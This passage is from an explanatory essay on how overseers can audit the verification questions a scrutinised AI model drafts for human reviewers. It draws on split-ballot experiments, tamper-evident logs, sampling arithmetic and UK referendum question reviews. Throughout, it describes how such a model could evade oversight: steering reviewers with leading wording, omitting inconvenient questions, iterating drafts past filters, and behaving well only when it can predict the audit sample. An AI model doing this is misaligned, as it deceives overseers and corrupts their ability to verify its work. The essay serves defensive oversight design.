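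Even a large, precisely measured effect can't show which wording is right. Hill and Roberts note that there is no absolute benchmark for comparing question formats. In one of their surveys, 64% of people agreed that the FBI director had told Congress about new emails from Hillary Clinton's server on October 28, 2016. Only 22% rejected a version that said he had not. Correcting for acquiescence gives 43%, but the director had told Congress, so the version that benefited from acquiescence produced the most accurate answers.

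The correction estimates what reviewers would say without acquiescence, but those answers may still be wrong. If 60% of reviewers believe the insulin tests are adequate, it doesn't follow that the tests are 60% likely to be adequate. To find out which wording leads to fewer mistakes, overseers again need old cases with known facts. If the versions produce very different answers on a new case, overseers have reason to leave the sub-claim unverified and give reviewers better evidence rather than accept the more common answer.

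The result also depends on the comparison wording. If the model under scrutiny writes both versions, it can make them equally leading, and the measured effect will be zero. If an opposing model writes the comparison question, it could push people towards "no", making even a neutral original appear to push them towards "yes". Suppose the neutral original gets 50% "yes" answers and the opponent's version gets 40%. The split ballot would show a ten-point effect even though the original steered nobody, and with about 390 people per wording, that difference would usually be statistically significant.

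## Can limits on a model's control of questions be audited?

Templates, random draws and independent rewriting protect reviewers only if people use them. An auditor from outside the review can confirm much of that use from records. But a question that followed every rule may still have steered the answers, and finding that out requires an experiment on people.

For the insulin program, an auditor would need to know four things:

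| What the auditor needs to know | In the insulin review | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who fixed each word? | Did the helper write the kidney question, or copy the model's wording? | Saved drafts |
| Which questions did the author discard? | Did someone drop a question about kidney patients? | Saved drafts |
| Did everyone follow the rules? | Did the words in the template come from the approved list? | Saved templates, lists and settings |
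| Did the question steer people anyway? | Would more people have said "no" to a different wording? | An experiment with randomly assigned wordings |

### What to record

Suppose the model under scrutiny drafts each question and a trusted weaker model rewrites it to fit a template. A usable record of one question might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Sub-claim and its author | "The tests included patients with kidney disease", written by the model under scrutiny |
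| Every draft, with its author and the author's version | Draft 1, model, version 4: "The tests include patients with kidney disease, don't they?" Draft 2, helper, version 2: "Does the test database list any patient with kidney disease?" |
| Template and slot values | "Does [document] list any patient with [condition]?"; test database; kidney disease |
| Order | Seventh of ten questions for this reviewer |
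| Evidence shown | The full patient list |
| Options shown | Yes; no; cannot tell; the question assumes something false |
| Answer | "No", from a person, after 50 seconds |

The drafts matter as much as the final text. From the final question alone, an auditor can't tell a neutral author from one that submitted twenty leading drafts until one passed a filter. Drafts also show when a helper changes almost nothing and passes on the model's false presuppositions. Recording how long each approval takes is useful for the same reason, since a person who approves each question after two seconds is only nominally its author.

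Version numbers let an auditor compare questions from before and after a round of training. If tag endings become more common in the model's first drafts, training is probably rewarding them, even if the helper removes them all before a reviewer sees the questions.

Saved drafts are weaker evidence about omissions. A model can leave out a question without ever drafting it, so the drafts may not mention kidneys. The auditor would have to compare the questions with a list of topics from someone else, such as a medical regulator.

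The record also needs protection. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, warn that malicious software could alter system logs and that insiders could falsify monitoring data or delete documentation. Software that the model can't control should therefore write each entry as the event happens. It can also attach a hash, a short code computed from the entry and the code before it. Changing an old entry changes its code and every code after it, so an auditor who kept a copy of the latest code can detect the change. A hash can't reveal that an entry was false or incomplete from the start.

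### How many questions to check

Nobody can read every question in a large system, so an auditor would check a random sample. If a share π of all questions are steered, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − π)ⁿ.

With π = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%.

But the auditor also has to recognise the steered question. If the auditor recognises a share r of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to

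1 − (1 − πr)ⁿ.

| Steered questions the auditor recognises | Chance of finding one in 300 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 38% | 68% | 787 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

The middle row uses the share of leading questions that the French news classifier found. The last row may be more accurate for an author that has learned to avoid obvious signs of leading.

The auditor's ability to recognise steered questions also determines how reassuring a clean result is. An auditor who never misses a steered question and finds none in 300 can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all questions are steered. If the auditor recognises only one in ten steered questions, the same result is compatible with almost 10% of all questions being steered.

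An auditor can't detect a missing topic or a misleading order from single questions, so the auditor should also check whole reviews. However, thirty reviews of ten questions each may be a worse sample than 300 questions drawn individually. If the model steers one question in one out of every ten reviews, or 1% of all its questions, 30 reviews will include a steered question 96% of the time. If it steers all ten questions in one out of every hundred reviews, the rate is still 1%, but 30 reviews will miss every steered question 74% of the time.

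The auditor should choose which reviews to sample only after the questions are final. A model that could predict the sample could behave well in those reviews and steer people in the others.

To find steering that nobody can recognise by reading, the auditor could run a split ballot on each sampled question, comparing it with a neutral version by another author. Testing 300 questions with 100 people per wording, enough to detect a 20-point effect, would take 60,000 answers. If three of the questions were steered by that much, the auditor would typically flag two or three of them, along with about 15 neutral ones that differed by chance, and would then have to retest all of them.

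### How Britain tests referendum questions

The UK's Electoral Commission, which is independent of the government, has audited the wording of questions for years. The *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* requires the Commission, when a bill proposes a referendum question, to publish any views it has on whether the question is intelligible, early enough for Parliament to consider them. The Commission interprets intelligibility as covering more than comprehension.

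The Electoral Commission's *Referendum on law-making powers of the National Assembly for Wales* (2010) sets out guidelines that a question should be easy to understand, to the point and unambiguous, and should not mislead voters or encourage them to consider one answer more favourably than another. The Commission takes about ten weeks to check a question. Researchers ask members of the public to answer it as if voting, mark difficult words, explain what they think it means and suggest improvements. The Commission also consults campaigners and experts on plain language.

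In Wales, this process found problems the drafters had missed. Some people read "devolved areas", meaning subjects that Parliament has handed over to the Welsh Assembly, as "deprived areas" or "developing areas". Some also felt that "Do you agree" made it harder to say no, although they raised this only after the researchers asked them to look for leading wording. The Commission proposed a new version but didn't have time to test all of its phrases on voters.

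The Scottish Government later chose the same opening words for its independence referendum. The table compares that case with the Commission's review of the question on leaving the European Union.

| | Scotland | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed question | Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country? | Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union? |
| Main complaint | "Do you agree" favours "yes" | The question names only one option, and "yes" means no change |
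| Tests | Interviews with 203 people; 10 focus groups with 62 people | 24 long interviews and 65 shorter ones; 5 focus groups |
| Question after the review | Should Scotland be an independent country? | The same question with "or leave the European Union" added, and "remain" and "leave" as the answers instead of "yes" and "no" |

Ipsos, which ran the Scottish tests in late 2012, reports in *Referendum on Scottish Independence* that people on both sides of the debate thought the original question was biased. They didn't expect this to affect the result much, except by swaying voters who were very undecided or "easily led". The Commission concluded that the wording could encourage people to vote yes, according to The Irish Times' *Scottish referendum wording altered*. The University of Edinburgh's *A Question of Fairness?* reports that the Scottish Government and both campaigns immediately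 accepted the new version.

When the Electoral Commission reviewed an earlier proposal for the question on EU membership in 2013, a few people didn't know that the UK was already a member, according to LSE's *The Electoral Commission's advice to Parliament*. Adding "remain" solved that, but the people who tested the yes-or-no versions still found them all somewhat biased. The Commission therefore offered Parliament another wording in case it decided to give up "yes" and "no", according to the advice printed in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 29th October 2013* (2013). Two years later the government put the yes-or-no version in its bill, and the Commission recommended replacing it with the other one. The Commission had itself suggested the wording it rejected, according to a commentary from the University of Cambridge. Voters answered the replacement question on 23 June 2016, according to the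 House of Commons committee report *Lessons learned from the EU Referendum* (PACAC, 2017).

### What the referendum tests measured

Interviews and focus groups show how people understand a question and whether they think it is fair, but they don't measure how its wording affects answers. The Electoral Commission (2015) said that the yes-or-no European question was "not significantly leading". It recommended changing the question because some campaigners and members of the public saw bias, which could have made them doubt the legitimacy of a vote to remain. Overseers of an insulin program have less reason to worry about whether a question looks biased. They need to know whether the wording changed any answers.

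Lord Ashcroft Polls' *Electoral Commission rejects SNP's biased referendum question* (2013) describes polls that tested three wordings of a question on Scottish independence. Support was 41% when the question began "Do you agree", 39% when it said "agree or disagree", and 33% when it asked whether Scotland should "become an independent country, or should it remain part of the United Kingdom". Ashcroft, a Conservative peer, considered the original wording partisan. The two-point difference could easily be chance. The eight-point difference is more convincing, but that version changed the verb as well as naming both options. None of the three was the Commission's recommended wording, so the figures don't show how much its change mattered.

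The reviews also depended on who complained. Renwick and Hazell, in *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions*, quote the Commission as saying that many of the public submissions seemed to follow one from UKIP, a party that wanted to leave, and that some used the same or similar text. The Labour Party, which wanted to stay, made no official submission. The Commission warned that such responses need not represent public opinion, but said it had seriously considered them. Renwick and Hazell suggest that when only one side is organised, the Commission should investigate further itself. An AI auditor who relied on objections from an opposing model would have the same problem, because a model can easily produce thousands of objections.

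Renwick and Hazell also argue that removing one bias may have introduced another. "Leave" works well in a campaign slogan and "remain" doesn't, and interviews about the ballot paper were unlikely to reveal this. An auditor of verification questions should similarly check how an approved wording works across a whole review, because it may affect later answers.

The Commission may suggest changes to the language and structure of a referendum question, but not to its substance. If it audited the insulin questions under the same limits, it could suggest removing "don't they?" but not adding a question about kidney patients.

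### What pollsters disclose

Opinion pollsters work faster than the Commission and mostly rely on disclosure afterwards. Professional bodies such as the American Association for Public Opinion Research and the British Polling Council expect them to publish the exact wording of the questions behind their results, so anyone who doubts a figure can read the question and test a different wording.

What UK Thinks' *What do you think of the new wording from the Electoral Commission* (2015) is one such record. It gives the polling company, the dates, the full question, the answer options and the results: 40% approved of the new European wording, 12% disapproved and 44% did neither. Readers can see that the question began by describing the government's previous plan, which may have influenced some answers.

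Overseers could publish the same details for verification questions, but this would cover only the questions behind published results. An auditor would need the drafts to see whether an author had tried six wordings and kept the most favourable, or had dropped a question because its answers were inconvenient. Disclosure also works only if someone reads it, and while journalists and rival campaigns take an interest in a national poll, few people would volunteer to read ten thousand questions about insulin software.

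### One question in months, thousands in minutes

The Commission's 2015 report on the European question was only its eleventh assessment of a referendum question, while a language model can write eleven questions in under a minute. If each assessment took ten weeks, one team assessing one question at a time would need almost two years for the ten insulin questions and about 190 years for a thousand.

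The expense of testing makes sense for a referendum question because millions of people answer it, but perhaps five people will ever read a given verification question. Templates are more like referendum questions, since overseers can use the same one in thousands of reviews. Testing 50 templates for ten weeks each would take ten teams about a year. The auditor would still have to check what the model put in the slots, but software can compare most slot values with an approved list.

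Voters also hear both campaigns for months before they read the ballot paper, and most have probably made up their minds by then. A reviewer may know nothing about the insulin program except the question and a short extract, so slightly slanted wording could sway the reviewer more.

People who draft referendum questions get little practice at steering answers, because they write one question and a country votes on it once. A model, however, could learn from the answers to thousands of questions, and may have since learned to exploit a template that passed its test last year. Auditors would therefore need to repeat their experiments on recent reviews.

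### What documents on AI oversight ask for

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. UK AISI has sketched one for an AI research assistant trained through debate and used inside an AI company. Much of the training relies on a simulated judge, a model that imitates human judgments. The developer therefore has to argue that people's judgments contain only limited systematic error, and that the simulation adds only a limited amount more. Random mistakes should cancel out during training, but mistakes caused by exploiting people's biases or emotions would not.

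As evidence for the first claim, AISI proposes trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where developers could compare people's judgments with the correct answers. AISI says this might not be enough, because people who judge mathematics well may do worse where nobody can check the answer, they may have biases that researchers don't know about, and it is unclear how much error is acceptable. Leading questions add another difficulty, because debaters may word their questions differently after further training.

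Under the sketch, developers would log and monitor their conversations with the assistant once it is in use, partly to spot attempts at manipulation. AISI also suggests regular external checks that the company is following its own deployment rules. But the sketch doesn't ask for a record of who worded the questions that judges answered in training.

Such a record would help with another weakness AISI identifies. A debater could define a term differently in different sub-claims, and a judge who sees only one sub-claim wouldn't notice. An auditor with all the sub-claims from a review could search for a term such as "relevant patients" and compare the definitions. The record should also state whether a person or a simulation gave each answer, because some wordings may sway only one of them.

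Ditz and colleagues, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and two research institutions, treat oversight as a security problem. They list eleven ways to attack it, from bribing the people in charge to overloading the network, and seven kinds of protection. The wording of questions isn't on the list of attacks, which they say is incomplete. The nearest entry is an attack on explanations, in which the AI system's output stays the same but its explanation becomes misleading. They argue that this can be more dangerous than having no explanation, because people trust a system that appears transparent. A reviewer who has answered clear but badly chosen questions could be overconfident for the same reason.

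The protections Ditz and colleagues recommend include an audit trail for analysing errors and assigning responsibility, but they don't specify that it should cover questions or drafts. They also say attackers might in future target amplified oversight, in which AI simplifies a task until people can supervise it. Verification questions are one way to simplify a task for this purpose.

Neither document describes the records that AI companies keep, so it is unclear whether any developer logs who words its verification questions. A company could show whether it does by publishing the complete record of one finished review, including discarded drafts.
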